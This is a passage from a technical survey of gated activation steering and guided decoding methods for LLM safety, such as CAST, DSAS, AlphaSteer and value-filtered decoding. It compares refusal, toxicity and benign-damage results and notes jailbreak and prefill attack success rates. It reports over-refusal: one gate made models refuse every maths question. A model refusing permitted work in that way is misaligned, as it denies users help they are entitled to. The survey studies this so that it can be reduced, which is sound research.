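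A model can also pass a test on its projection and still behave abnormally. *ContextEcho* (2026) studies models whose character drifts during long coding sessions. Adding the Assistant Axis to every token of Qwen 3 32B moved the projection back towards the Assistant's range, but a judge's score of the model's behaviour didn't recover. That experiment steered uniformly at a single layer, whereas Lu and colleagues capped activations at several layers, so it doesn't show that capping would fail in the same sessions.

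### Thresholds in other languages

Lu and colleagues set their threshold with English text. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, tested whether that threshold suits other languages. They translated a sample of the roles and questions and located the default Assistant of Qwen3-32B in 31 languages, averaging over the eight layers that Lu and colleagues capped.

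English was the only language whose average projection was above the English threshold. In the other 30, the model's unprompted character fell below it on average, so capping would raise the projection of the average benign reply. Languages with little text on the web generally fell furthest below the threshold, and the rank correlation between a language's share of web pages and its projection was 0.83. Capping would therefore change replies most for speakers of those languages, even though the replies may not have needed changing.

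Yoo and colleagues measured projections but not the quality of capped replies, so the size of the damage is unknown. Some of the extra steering might be useful, because models tend to comply with harmful requests more often in these languages. Across nine languages, steering towards the Assistant lowered the rate of clear help with harmful requests from 51% to 23%. But a threshold that edits nearly every reply in a language works much like uniform steering there.

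The obvious fix would be to set a separate threshold for each language. The direction of the Assistant Axis also varies by language. The cosine between a language's own axis and the English one ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili, compared with 0.97 between two separate English runs. Yet steering towards the Assistant with a language's own axis beat using the English one by a statistically significant margin at only one strength, where the difference was 1.8 percentage points. Adjusting the threshold may therefore do more to spare benign replies than recomputing the axis.

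## Gates that decide which inputs are steered

A threshold rule uses the steering vector both to decide whether to edit an activation and to make the edit. A gate separates these two jobs. It has its own detector, which developers fit on examples of inputs to correct and inputs to leave alone, and they can pair it with many different edits. Most gated methods have the form

$$h' = h + g(h)\,\alpha v$$

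where $g(h)$ lies between 0 and 1. If $g$ is exactly 0 at every token and layer, the output is unchanged. If $g$ is merely small, every activation moves a little and the output is only approximately the same.

### One decision per prompt

CAST, short for conditional activation steering, makes a single yes/no decision for each prompt. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, pair a refusal vector $v$ with a condition vector $c$, the main direction of variation in a mixed set of harmful and harmless prompts. The gate is

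$$g(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \dfrac{|c \cdot h|}{\|c\|\,\|h\|} > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The fraction is the cosine between the activation and its projection onto $c$. In some layers harmful prompts have the lower values, so the developer reverses the inequality. The program runs this test once, while the model reads the prompt. If the gate opens, the program adds $v$ at the chosen layers for every token of the reply. Otherwise it adds nothing, so steering does not change the reply to a benign prompt.

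To fit the gate, the researchers generated 4,050 harmful prompts and paired each with a harmless instruction from the Alpaca dataset. They then tested seven models on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new Alpaca instructions. These are the refusal rates for four of them:

| Model | Harmful: unsteered | Harmful: uniform steering | Harmful: CAST | Harmless: unsteered | Harmless: uniform steering | Harmless: CAST |
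|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8% | 100% | 90.7% | 0% | 96.4% | 2.2% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 98.0% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 91.8% | 2.4% |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8% | 99.3% | 88.2% | 0.2% | 94.8% | 6.8% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7% | 84.4% | 86.7% | 3.0% | 80.6% | 3.2% |

Across all seven models, CAST raised refusals of harmless prompts by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points.

The threshold has to be tuned separately for each model. Useful values were between 0 and 0.1 for Hermes 2 Pro and between 0.4 and 0.6 for Zephyr. Lee and colleagues chose the threshold, layer and direction of the inequality that gave the best F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark of collateral damage, uses the same criterion in its version of CAST.

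A high F1 score on a balanced sample can be misleading when most real traffic is benign. Suppose one gate setting opens on 95% of harmful prompts and 5% of benign ones, while another opens on 85% of harmful prompts and 0.1% of benign ones. On a balanced sample, their F1 scores are 0.95 and 0.92. A search that maximizes F1 would pick the first setting, even though it alters 50 times as many benign answers.

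The harmless test prompts also came from the same dataset as the harmless examples used to fit the gate. When Sheng and colleagues tried CAST on other benign prompts, three models scored 0% on both GSM8K and MATH500, a set of competition problems. The similarity values for maths questions fell mostly on the harmful side of the threshold, so the models refused them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still answered 90.0% of the safe XSTest questions, down from 92.4%, although those questions are meant to look dangerous. A gate can therefore pass a test for over-refusal and still fail on a whole subject missing from its examples.

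### A strength for every token

Dynamically scaled activation steering (DSAS), the method behind the banana experiment, sets the strength separately for each token at each layer. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues write it as a mixture of the original activation $t$ and the steered one $T(t)$:

$$T'(t) = (1-g(t))\,t + g(t)\,T(t), \qquad g(t) = \sigma(\theta \cdot t + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ converts any score into a probability. With ordinary vector addition, $T(t) = t + \lambda v$, the mixture becomes $t + g(t)\lambda v$.

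The weights $\theta$ and $b$ come from a logistic regression that separates the source set from the control set. The researchers had no labels for individual words, so they averaged each sentence's activations before fitting. They also reduced each average to five numbers, because 64 sentences are too few to fit thousands of weights reliably. During generation, the program applies the resulting gate to single tokens.

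This gate never reaches zero. A score of −3 gives a gate value of 0.047 and a score of −6 gives 0.0025, so even a token scored as clearly benign is steered slightly, and these small edits carry over to later layers and tokens. The gates' classifications are also often uncertain. On 600 new comments, half of them toxic, the gates classified 76% to 80% correctly, depending on the model.

If the training data carry no useful signal, the gate stays near 0.5 and steers everything at about half strength. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues call this a safe fallback because it does no more harm than ordinary steering, but it leaves benign inputs unprotected. They suggest either skipping layers where the classifier is inaccurate or multiplying the gate by $\max(0,\, 2A-1)$, where $A$ is the classifier's cross-validation accuracy. This factor is 0 at chance accuracy (50%) and 0.5 at 75% accuracy.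 Either remedy can turn off steering at an entire layer, but neither makes the gate zero for a particular benign token at a layer where steering remains on.

In a test on Qwen 2.5 1.5B with steering after the feed-forward step, the gate prevented about four-fifths of the damage that uniform steering did to perplexity and MMLU accuracy. Uniform steering cut the toxicity score from 25.5% to 6.6%, but raised perplexity on Wikipedia sentences from 13.65 to 17.24 and lowered MMLU accuracy from 60.8% to 55.6%. With the gate and twice the steering strength, toxicity was 6.4%, perplexity 14.38 and MMLU accuracy 59.7%. At the output of the attention step, where uniform steering did less damage, the gate lowered perplexity only from 14.26 to 13.91. The gate slowed generation on this model by about 7% when requests were handled one at a time.

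MERA, as Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues describe it, also varies the steering strength with the input. It scales the edit to an activation's distance from the boundary between bad and good examples, with a margin set by cross-validation. It can abstain, leaving the activation unchanged, but it assumes that the examples to protect are the same as the target examples. It therefore doesn't suit the banana experiment, where the targets were refusals.

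*AdaSteer* (2025) computes one strength for a direction towards refusal and another for a direction towards compliance. For jailbreaks it raises the refusal strength, and for benign prompts it raises the compliance strength. Even when the method works as intended, it therefore steers benign inputs too, pushing the model to be more willing to answer. The paper reports little effect on benign performance in tests on three models.

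### Gating an image model

DSAS also works on image generators, with gates on parts of the image instead of tokens. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested it on DMD2, a diffusion model that makes an image in one denoising step. They used blurring as a stand-in for removing offensive content, and tried to blur images of bananas, phones, castles, apples, astronauts and elephants. For each subject, they fitted the method on 32 prompts that mentioned it, blurred versions of those prompts as targets, and 32 unrelated prompts as controls.

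They then generated images from 16 new prompts of each kind and measured how well each image matched the description "A blurry image" and how similar it was to the unsteered image. Uniform steering blurred related and unrelated images equally. With the gate, images of the chosen object became much blurrier as the steering strength rose, while unrelated images stayed closer to their originals but still changed.

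The gate was better at selecting images than at selecting objects within them. In a picture of a banana on a napkin, the blur sometimes concentrated on the banana, but it usually spread over the whole image and changed the napkin too, even though the napkin was acceptable. This gate is therefore too coarse to protect the acceptable parts of an image that also contains something unacceptable.

### A map that vanishes on benign activations

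Sheng and colleagues' method, AlphaSteer, has no separate classifier. It multiplies each activation by a matrix $\Delta$ and adds the result:

$$h' = h + \lambda \Delta h$$

The aim is for $\Delta h$ to be zero when $h$ comes from a benign prompt and to equal the refusal vector $r$ when it comes from a harmful one. Sheng and colleagues achieve the first part by keeping every row of $\Delta$ in the null space of the benign activations, which is the set of directions at right angles to all of them. $\Delta$ then maps each of those activations, and any linear combination of them, to zero.

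Take three dimensions and two benign activations, $(1, 2, 0)$ and $(3, 1, 0)$. Their span is the plane in which the third number is zero, and their null space is the third axis. Suppose a harmful prompt has the activation $(1, 1, 2)$ and the refusal vector is $(1, 0, 0)$. This matrix does what is needed:

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\0\\0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

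A new benign activation in the plane, such as $(5, -4, 0)$, is also left unsteered. But the constraint does not protect benign inputs outside the sampled span. A benign activation of $(2, 1, 0.4)$ receives a fifth of the refusal vector, and one of $(2, 1, 2)$ receives all of it.

In a real model, the protection is approximate even for the benign prompts used to compute it. Sheng and colleagues collected activations at the last token of about 14,000 benign prompts. For each of a set of perpendicular directions, they summed the squares of the activations' components along that direction. A true null direction would have a sum of zero, but with so many varied prompts there may be few or no such directions. They therefore treated the 60% of directions with the smallest sums as null. Benign activations have small but nonzero components along these directions, so they still get a small edit.

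A least-squares fit on 2,000 harmful prompts determines the rest. It minimizes the squared distance between $\Delta h$ and $r$ on those prompts, plus a penalty on large matrices. The solution has an exact formula and took 90 seconds to compute, while fine-tuning the same model to refuse took 20 minutes.

These are results for two of the models Sheng and colleagues tested. Each maths test had 100 questions:

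| Model | Attacks resisted | Safe XSTest questions answered | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, unsteered | 20.6% | 97.2% | 67% | 96% |
| with CAST | 67.3% | 93.6% | 0% | 0% |
| with AlphaSteer | 97.3% | 95.6% | 65% | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B, unsteered | 24.7% | 82.0% | 44% | 79% |
| with CAST | 73.0% | 76.4% | 0% | 0% |
| with AlphaSteer | 98.2% | 79.2% | 43% | 79% |

The benign sample included 900 maths problems, so good maths scores might only be due to the test resembling the sample. To check this, the researchers removed all the maths data and fitted the matrix again. The GSM8K score fell from 95% to 91% on Qwen2.5-7B and by at most one point on the other two models. By their measure, the benign span still covered an average of 0.92 of a maths activation, down from 0.97. Other benign prompts evidently use most of the same directions as maths. Coverage could be much lower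 for a subject or language further from the sample.

When the researchers replaced the linear regression with a more flexible model, a small neural network, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct resisted slightly more attacks (93.4% instead of 91.9%), but the share of safe XSTest questions it answered fell from 91.2% to 63.6%. They suspect the network overfit.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues raise the same concern about AlphaSteer itself, because the number of values in $\Delta$ grows with the square of the activation's length. They compared the methods on toxicity, choosing for each one the setting that removed the most toxicity while raising Wikipedia perplexity by at most 5% and lowering MMLU by at most 3%. These are the toxicity scores:

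| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| Uniform vector addition | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Vector addition with DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| MERA | 13.2% | 4.6% | 15.3% |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4% | 6.9% | 16.3% |

A gate doesn't guarantee a better trade-off than steering every input. CAST, MERA and AlphaSteer all removed less toxicity from Gemma 2's outputs than uniform steering did within the same limits. CAST barely changed the model's MMLU score, but only because its gate rarely opened, even on prompts that needed steering. The researchers who ran this comparison designed DSAS and found it best, and AlphaSteer's developers likewise found their own method best.

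### Gating single dimensions

Once a token-level gate opens, it normally lets through the whole steering vector. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, add gates for each dimension of the activation, so that the edit skips numbers that don't need to change:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, g(h)\,\big(m^{\text{sep}} \odot m^{\text{post}}(h)\big) \odot v$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying dimension by dimension. The outer gate $g$ comes from CAST or DSAS, and each entry of the two masks is 0 or 1.

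The separability mask, $m^{\text{sep}}$, is fixed in advance. For each dimension, the researchers estimate the probability that a random bad example has a higher value than a random good one. A probability near 0.5 means the dimension carries no information about the behaviour. With 700 examples of each kind, they keep only dimensions where the probability is below about 0.39 or above about 0.61.

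The posterior mask, $m^{\text{post}}$, depends on the current token. It models the values from bad and good examples in each dimension as separate bell curves and edits the dimension only if the current value has a higher probability density under the bad curve. Suppose bad examples average 2 in some dimension, good ones average 0, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The curves cross at 1, so the method edits a value of 1.3 but not 0.4.

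If the outer gate is even slightly open, a benign activation will probably change in some dimensions, though many will stay exactly the same. When a dimension only just passes the separability test and its good and bad curves are equally wide, about 42% of good examples fall on the bad side of the point where the curves cross. Across thousands of dimensions, a benign activation will almost always fall on the bad side in some. Exact preservation therefore depends on the outer gate closing fully, which is possible in CAST but not with the sigmoid gate in DSAS.

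Fereidouni and colleagues tested Gemma-3 4B and Qwen-3 1.7B on toxicity, with the same limits on perplexity and MMLU as in the DSAS comparison. Here they measured MMLU as the probability the model assigned to the correct option.

| Toxic continuations | Gemma-3 4B | Qwen-3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 6.52% | 6.42% |
| CAST | 3.70% | 3.56% |
| CAST with GAPS | 2.14% | 2.12% |
| DSAS | 3.52% | 4.06% |
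| DSAS with GAPS | 0.48% | 2.32% |

At these settings, the extra gates strengthened the correction but did not reduce side effects. On Gemma-3, Wikipedia perplexity was 16.06 without steering, 15.76 with DSAS and 16.54 with DSAS and GAPS. Most of the gain came from the posterior mask, which outperformed the separability mask in seven of eight comparisons covering toxicity and the removal of concepts such as "football" and "church".

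The posterior mask gives bad and good text equal prior probability. Fereidouni and colleagues suggest lowering the prior for bad text when most inputs are benign. In the example above, a prior of 1% would move the crossing point from 1 to 3.3. The mask would then edit that dimension in only about one in 2,000 good examples, but also in only a tenth of the bad ones.

### Training against side effects

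Another approach accepts that gates make mistakes and tries to make the mistakes harmless. Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, train the model so that steering does little on benign inputs, and only then steer it. Their method, KL-then-steer, minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{v}\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(M_v(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, B(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where $B$ is the base model, $M_v$ is the model in training with steering vector $v$ added, and $x$ is an ordinary question. At each steered training step, the program draws a random vector for a concept such as crime or anger, with a random strength and sign. Some steps use no vector, which helps the model keep its normal behaviour when nobody steers it.

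Taken literally, this objective would teach the model to ignore steering altogether. Steering still works on jailbreaks because they look very different from the training questions. For the same reason, steering may also affect unusual but harmless prompts.

The researchers tested the method on Llama-2-7B-Chat. MT-Bench is a set of 80 conversations on subjects such as coding and role-play, and GPT-4 scores the model's replies out of 10. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the start of a harmful answer and the model continues it.

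| Model and steering strength | MT-Bench score | Jailbreaks that succeed | Prefill attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 0 | 6.53 | 20.3% | 92% |
| Original, 0.5 | 6.05 | 19.3% | 86% |
| Original, 0.75 | 4.67 | 17.6% | 74% |
| KL-then-steer, 0 | 6.63 | 20.4% | 90% |
| KL-then-steer, 0.5 | 6.43 | 17.7% | 88% |
| KL-then-steer, 0.75 | 5.17 | 17.6% | 74% |

The training recovered most of the lost quality at a strength of 0.5, but the model still lost more than a point at 0.75. The correction was also weak throughout, with at least 17% of jailbreaks succeeding.

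KL-then-steer training changes the weights, so the model no longer gives the base model's exact output when the gate is closed. A good gate may make the training unnecessary. Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier, classified all the MT-Bench questions as safe, and the original model with this gate did about as well as the KL-then-steer model without a gate. A probe on the model's own activations, which needs less compute, classified only 80% of them as safe. Retraining is more useful with a gate like this probe, which steers the other 20% by mistake.

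A later variant of DSAS moves the same idea into the gate and leaves the model's weights alone. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues train the gate and the edit together, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{source}\to\text{target}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{control}}$$

The first term decreases as steered source activations become more similar to target activations. The control term is the squared distance between a control sentence's average activations with and without steering. Without the control term, the gate learns to stay near 1 for every input, because nothing else in the loss penalizes unnecessary steering.

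On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, raising the penalty $\gamma$ from 0.02 to 1 improved MMLU from 59.9% to 60.6%, close to the base model's 60.8%, and left toxicity at about 12%, compared with 25.5% without steering. At $\gamma = 50$, MMLU matched the base model, but toxicity rose to 23%, so most of the benefit of steering was lost.

In this version, the researchers also replaced the sigmoid with a ReLU, which returns zero for any negative score. A benign token can then pass through a layer exactly unchanged. Training doesn't guarantee this, though. The penalty applies to each sentence's average activation, so it can miss changes to different tokens that cancel each other out.

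### When a gate opens by mistake

When a blocking filter wrongly flags a prompt, the user gets no answer and can see that something went wrong. A gate that opens by mistake changes how the model writes its answer, and the result may not be a refusal even if the gate applies a refusal vector. In Lee and colleagues' tests, uniform steering made one model, Danube 3 Chat, refuse only 46% of harmless prompts. On that model, a wrongly opened gate would more often alter the answer than cause a refusal, and the user would see no sign of the change.

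An answer steered by mistake may still be good, which is an advantage over blocking, but steering may also change it in ways unrelated to the target behaviour. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering for one behaviour affects others, using 67 behaviours and three models, and found that side effects are common. Their size depends mainly on the target behaviour, and the model's unsteered activations predict their direction better than simple baselines do. A developer could therefore estimate what a wrongly opened gate would change before deciding how easily the gate should open.

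The average damage on benign inputs is the fraction that the gate steers times the average damage steering does to those inputs. In Stickland and colleagues' tests, steering the original model at a strength of 0.5 lowered its MT-Bench score by 0.48 points. If the probe steered a representative fifth of the questions, the average loss would be about 0.1 points. A better gate reduces the fraction of benign inputs that are steered, while KL-then-steer reduces the damage to each steered input.

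Hard and soft gates distribute their errors differently. Suppose a weak steering vector at full strength causes a divergence of 2.5 nats over a 500-token reply. A hard gate that opens on 5% of benign prompts causes an average divergence of 0.125 nats and leaves the other 95% of replies identical. A soft gate that stays at 0.05 for every token causes only about 0.006 nats, because divergence grows with the square of the strength, but it slightly changes the distribution of every reply. The soft gate is therefore better for avoiding large changes, but someone who needs identical text is better served by the hard gate.

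Like a prompt filter, CAST's gate makes the same decision for every reply to a borderline question, even if most of those replies would have been acceptable without steering. A per-token gate can wait until the text starts to go wrong, but by then the opening is already written. Another option is to generate the first draft without steering, check it with an output filter, and steer a second draft only if the first fails. Every draft that passes then reaches the user unchanged, after a delay while the filter runs.

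## Guidance during generation

Guidance uses a second signal to change a language model's next-token probabilities or an image model's denoising steps. Like activation steering, guidance in its simplest form acts at every step of every output.

### Experts and anti-experts

*DExperts* (2021) combines the base model with two others, an expert $E$ that models desirable text and an anti-expert $A$ that models undesirable text. The program adds the difference between their token scores, times a strength $\alpha$, to the base model's scores. With $s$ for the text so far and $y$ for the next token, this amounts to

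$$M(y \mid s) \propto B(y \mid s)\left(\frac{E(y \mid s)}{A(y \mid s)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The ratio reflects every difference between the two extra models, including differences in style unrelated to whether a text is acceptable. Suppose someone asks how to wrap a present, and the base model can open with "First", "Lay" or "You", all of which always lead to acceptable answers. The expert gives these openings probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the anti-expert gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the ratios are 1.5, 1 and 0.33.

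| | Base model | Guidance, $\alpha = 1$ | Guidance, $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "First" | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| "Lay" | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| "You" | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| KL divergence from base (nats) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

The output needed no correction, so the whole change is a side effect. This is the change at just one token, and guidance continues at the next.

### Weighting tokens by how the text will end

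The ideal form of guidance is the token-by-token rule for conditioning on an acceptable ending. Let $V(s)$ be the probability of such an ending if the base model continues from $s$. By Bayes' rule, the next token then has probability

$$Q(y \mid s) = B(y \mid s)\,\frac{V(s, y)}{V(s)}$$

$V(s)$ is the average of $V(s,y)$ over the possible next tokens, so these probabilities already sum to one. Multiplying them along a text of $T$ tokens, with $s_t$ for the prompt plus the first $t$ tokens, gives

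$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} B(y_t \mid s_{t-1})\,\frac{V(s_t)}{V(s_{t-1})} = B(\text{text})\,\frac{V(s_T)}{V(s_0)}$$

The intermediate values cancel, leaving only $V(s_T)$ and $V(s_0)$. $V(s_T)$ is 1 if the finished text is acceptable and 0 if it isn't, and $V(s_0)$ is the base model's success rate on the prompt. The result is exactly the conditioned distribution, which removes every unacceptable output with the smallest possible change to the base model's distribution.

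If $V(s,y)$ is the same for every next token, the ratio is 1 and the ideal rule changes nothing. In the present-wrapping example, it would leave the probabilities of "First", "Lay" and "You" at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If answers opening with "You" end acceptably only a quarter of the time and the others always do, the rule gives 0.59, 0.35 and 0.06. Expert guidance with $\alpha = 1$ also cut "You" to 0.06, but it raised the odds of "First" against "Lay" from 1.7 to 2.5, while the ideal rule keeps them at 1.7.

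### Estimating the ending

Computing $V$ exactly would require summing over every possible continuation. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) instead trains a predictor on partial texts to estimate it, and multiplies each token's probability by the predictor's output. With a perfect predictor, this would be the ideal rule. The paper's goals included controlling formality and topic.

With an imperfect predictor, the intermediate values no longer cancel. The score for a partial text may differ from the average score of its continuations, and each mismatch leaves an extra factor in the probability of the whole text. Suppose two tokens are equally likely and equally safe, but the predictor scores them 0.99 and 0.90. Their probabilities become 52.4% and 47.6%, a change of about 0.0011 nats. Over 500 such tokens, the change adds up to almost 0.6 nats, when it should be zero.

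Many later methods also use the estimate in a different formula. According to *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov et al., 2026), they commonly multiply each token's probability by $e^{\lambda V}$, so the change in the odds between two tokens depends on the difference between their values, whereas under the ideal rule it depends on their ratio. With $\lambda = 4$, the odds between tokens with values of 1 and 0.9 shift by a factor of 1.49, although the ideal factor is 1.11. At values of 0.02 and 0.01, where the text is almost certain to end badly, the factor is 1.04, and the ideal is 2. Exponential weighting with this $\lambda$ therefore changes safe text too much and dangerous text too little, even if the values are exact.

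*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) also scores partial texts and offers a second way to use the scores. The program samples several short blocks of text from the base model, keeps the one with the highest score and continues from there. As with best-of-$n$ selection, it does this even when all the blocks would have been acceptable.

### Masking forbidden tokens

When the output must follow a strict format, such as valid computer code, a program can set the probability of every forbidden token to zero at each step, rescale the rest and sample. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows that this is the smallest change to the model's distribution at each step, measured by KL divergence. Over a whole text, however, it can be far from the smallest change.

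*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example with strings of five binary digits. The model gives each of the 32 strings the same probability. The format allows any string that starts with 1, but a string that starts with 0 must continue with zeros. That leaves 17 valid strings, and conditioning would give each a probability of 1/17. With masking, the first digit is still 0 half the time, and the remaining digits must then be zeros, so 00000 gets a probability of 1/2 and the other 16 valid strings get 1/32 each. Masking changes the model's distribution by a total of 1.39 nats, compared with 0.63 for conditioning.

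In general, masking divides the probability of a valid text by the share of probability on permitted tokens at each step. These shares are never above 1, so no valid text becomes less likely. In the example, the 16 strings that start with 1 keep exactly the probability they had, and 00000 receives all the probability that the invalid strings lost. A program could also draw each token normally and redraw only the forbidden ones, which would leave every output that was already valid unchanged. Masking is therefore good at leaving acceptable outputs alone, but it can replace many unacceptable ones with the same text, one that the base model would rarely have written.

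*AdapTrack* (2025) targets the model's distribution conditioned on valid output, so any two valid texts keep their relative odds. Matching that distribution exactly can take a lot of computation. In *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) accept some distortion to use much less computation, and report task performance comparable to that of distortion-free methods.

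### A threshold on the forecast

Value-filtered decoding, proposed by Einbinder and colleagues, masks tokens based on a forecast of how the output will end. It forbids any token whose estimated value $V(s,y)$ is below a threshold $c$ and leaves the relative odds of the other tokens unchanged. An error in the estimate matters only if it moves a token across the threshold.

They also prove a limit on how often the filter disturbs good outputs. Suppose the base model answers a prompt safely with probability $p$. Among its safe answers, the share in which the value ever falls below $c$ is at most

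$$\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}$$

The proof tracks the odds of an unsafe ending, $(1-V)/V$, where $V$ is the probability of a safe ending given the text so far. These odds start at $(1-p)/p$, and their average over texts that end safely stays at that value as the text grows. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the odds for such a text ever reach a given level is at most the starting value divided by that level. The filter acts when the odds exceed $(1-c)/c$, so the chance that it acts on a text that would end safely is at most $\frac{c(1-p)}{p(1-c)}$.

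The bound on the share of safe answers disturbed is tightest on benign prompts. For a prompt that the base model answers safely 99% of the time, a threshold of $c = 0.1$ disturbs at most 0.11% of the safe answers, $c = 0.5$ at most 1%, and $c = 0.9$ at most 9%. If the base model is safe only half the time, the limit at $c = 0.5$ is 100%, so the bound gives no protection.

It holds only for the true values. When the values are estimated, Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold using a held-out sample of safe answers, so that the filter changes no more than a chosen share of them. They report better trade-offs between safety, helpfulness and similarity to the base model than earlier methods. As with any calibration, the guarantee depends on new prompts resembling the sample.

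### Barrier functions for text

Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, apply a robot's safety filter to next-token choice. Their barrier function $h$ comes from a sentiment classifier. It is the score for positive sentiment minus the larger of the scores for neutral and negative, so it is above zero when the text reads as positive. The filter permits a token only if

$$h(s, y) \ge \gamma\, h(s)$$

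and rescales the probabilities of the permitted tokens. At $\gamma = 0$ this is an ordinary blocklist, which forbids any token that would make the text non-positive. At $\gamma = 1$ the text may never become less positive than it already is. Values in between limit how fast positivity may fall. If $h$ is 0.8 and $\gamma$ is 0.6, for example, the filter rejects a token that would lower $h$ to 0.4, although the text would still be positive.

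Stricter rules can lead to fewer rejections. In the first test, Llama 3 8B continued a sentence beginning "Everyone says you will be a good researcher in the future, but" for up to 30 tokens. At each token, the program checked candidates in order of probability until 30 passed. The blocklist rejected an average of 210 candidates per text, compared with 138 for a mild barrier ($\gamma = 0.2$) and 162 for a stronger one ($\gamma = 0.7$). The blocklist let the text stay near the edge of the allowed region, where many next tokens are forbidden, while the barrier kept it further inside. The drone filter that looked ahead similarly made fewer corrections in total.

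*Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2025) reports less consistent results from a later test with 50 openings, in which another language model scored naturalness and positivity.

| | Rejected candidates per text | Naturalness | Positivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0.375 | 0.242 |
| Blocklist ($\gamma = 0$) | 368 | 0.358 | 0.368 |
| $\gamma = 0.2$ | 299 | 0.333 | 0.356 |
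| $\gamma = 0.4$ | 469 | 0.364 | 0.363 |
| $\gamma = 0.6$ | 335 | 0.347 | 0.350 |
| $\gamma = 0.8$ | 575 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| $\gamma = 1$ | 10,500 | 0.324 | 0.660 |

Only two of the barrier settings rejected fewer candidates than the blocklist, and only one scored higher for naturalness. At $\gamma = 1$ the text degenerated into a string of cheerful hashtags. The number of rejected candidates is a rough measure of change, since rejecting one likely token can matter more than rejecting a hundred unlikely ones. The researchers chose openings that the unfiltered model had continued in a non-positive way, so the test doesn't show what the filter does to text that needs no correction.

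The classifier is probably the weakest part, because its developers trained it on whole texts and here it classifies unfinished ones. Miyaoka and Inoue give the example "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!", which a filter may reject after three words. They instead draw three tokens at a time and test the longer text. With two candidate blocks per step, this version produced only positive texts and scored 0.722 for naturalness. Picking the better of two blocks without a filter scored 0.592 and left 30% of texts non-positive.

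Two successors focus on the corrections. In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) object that a barrier filter lets text come arbitrarily close to the toxicity threshold, and they require a minimum distance from it. They demonstrate this in simulations on a small transformer. The margin guards against classifier errors, but it also makes the filter change some text that would have passed the original test. *RBCBF* estimates how risk builds up over a text and returns to an earlier token when necessary, so it can replace a bad opening instead of only adjusting what follows.

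### Guiding only the uncertain tokens

A single language model can serve as its own expert and anti-expert if the program runs it with two different prompts. This is the text version of classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation. The guided distribution is proportional to

$$B(y \mid c, s)\left(\frac{B(y \mid c, s)}{B(y \mid \bar c, s)}\right)^{\omega - 1}$$

where $c$ is the user's prompt, $\bar c$ is a negative prompt and $\omega$ is usually above 1.

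Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, apply guidance only where the model is unsure of the next token. They measure uncertainty by entropy, $-\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y)$, which is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads out. When the entropy exceeds a threshold, the method adds the words "OUTPUT ERROR" to the context, computes a second set of probabilities and guides away from them. At all other tokens, it samples from the base model.

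The method was tested on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, with scores averaged over eight runs. Qwen3-8B scored 73.8% without guidance and 73.3% with guidance at every token. Guiding only the tokens with entropy above 1.5, which were 1.9% of the total, raised the score to 78.3%. Guiding only the other 98% gave 71.7%. On Qwen3-32B, guidance at every token lowered the score by almost 7 points, while guiding only high-entropy tokens raised it at four of the five thresholds tested.

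The gain on Qwen3-8B is 11 more correct answers out of 240, and it depends on the threshold. The model scored 75.4% at a threshold of 1.0 and 75.0% at 2.0. The harm from constant guidance is better supported, since constant guidance lowered the scores of four of the five models. It is less clear why guidance helps at uncertain tokens. Negative prompts with no relevant meaning, such as "apple", also improved results, though by less than "OUTPUT ERROR".

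Entropy measures the model's uncertainty, and uncertain tokens are often acceptable. After "So long and thanks for", the continuations "all", "the", "your" and "that" have an entropy of about 1.2. A gate that applies guidance above an entropy of 1.0 would act there, even though all four are fine. Entropy gates thus leave alone the tokens that guidance was least likely to change, and apply it to the uncertain ones, where the base model's variety comes from. That may suit mathematics, where most of the variety doesn't matter as long as the answer is right, but it is poorly suited to preserving the model's distribution over stories.

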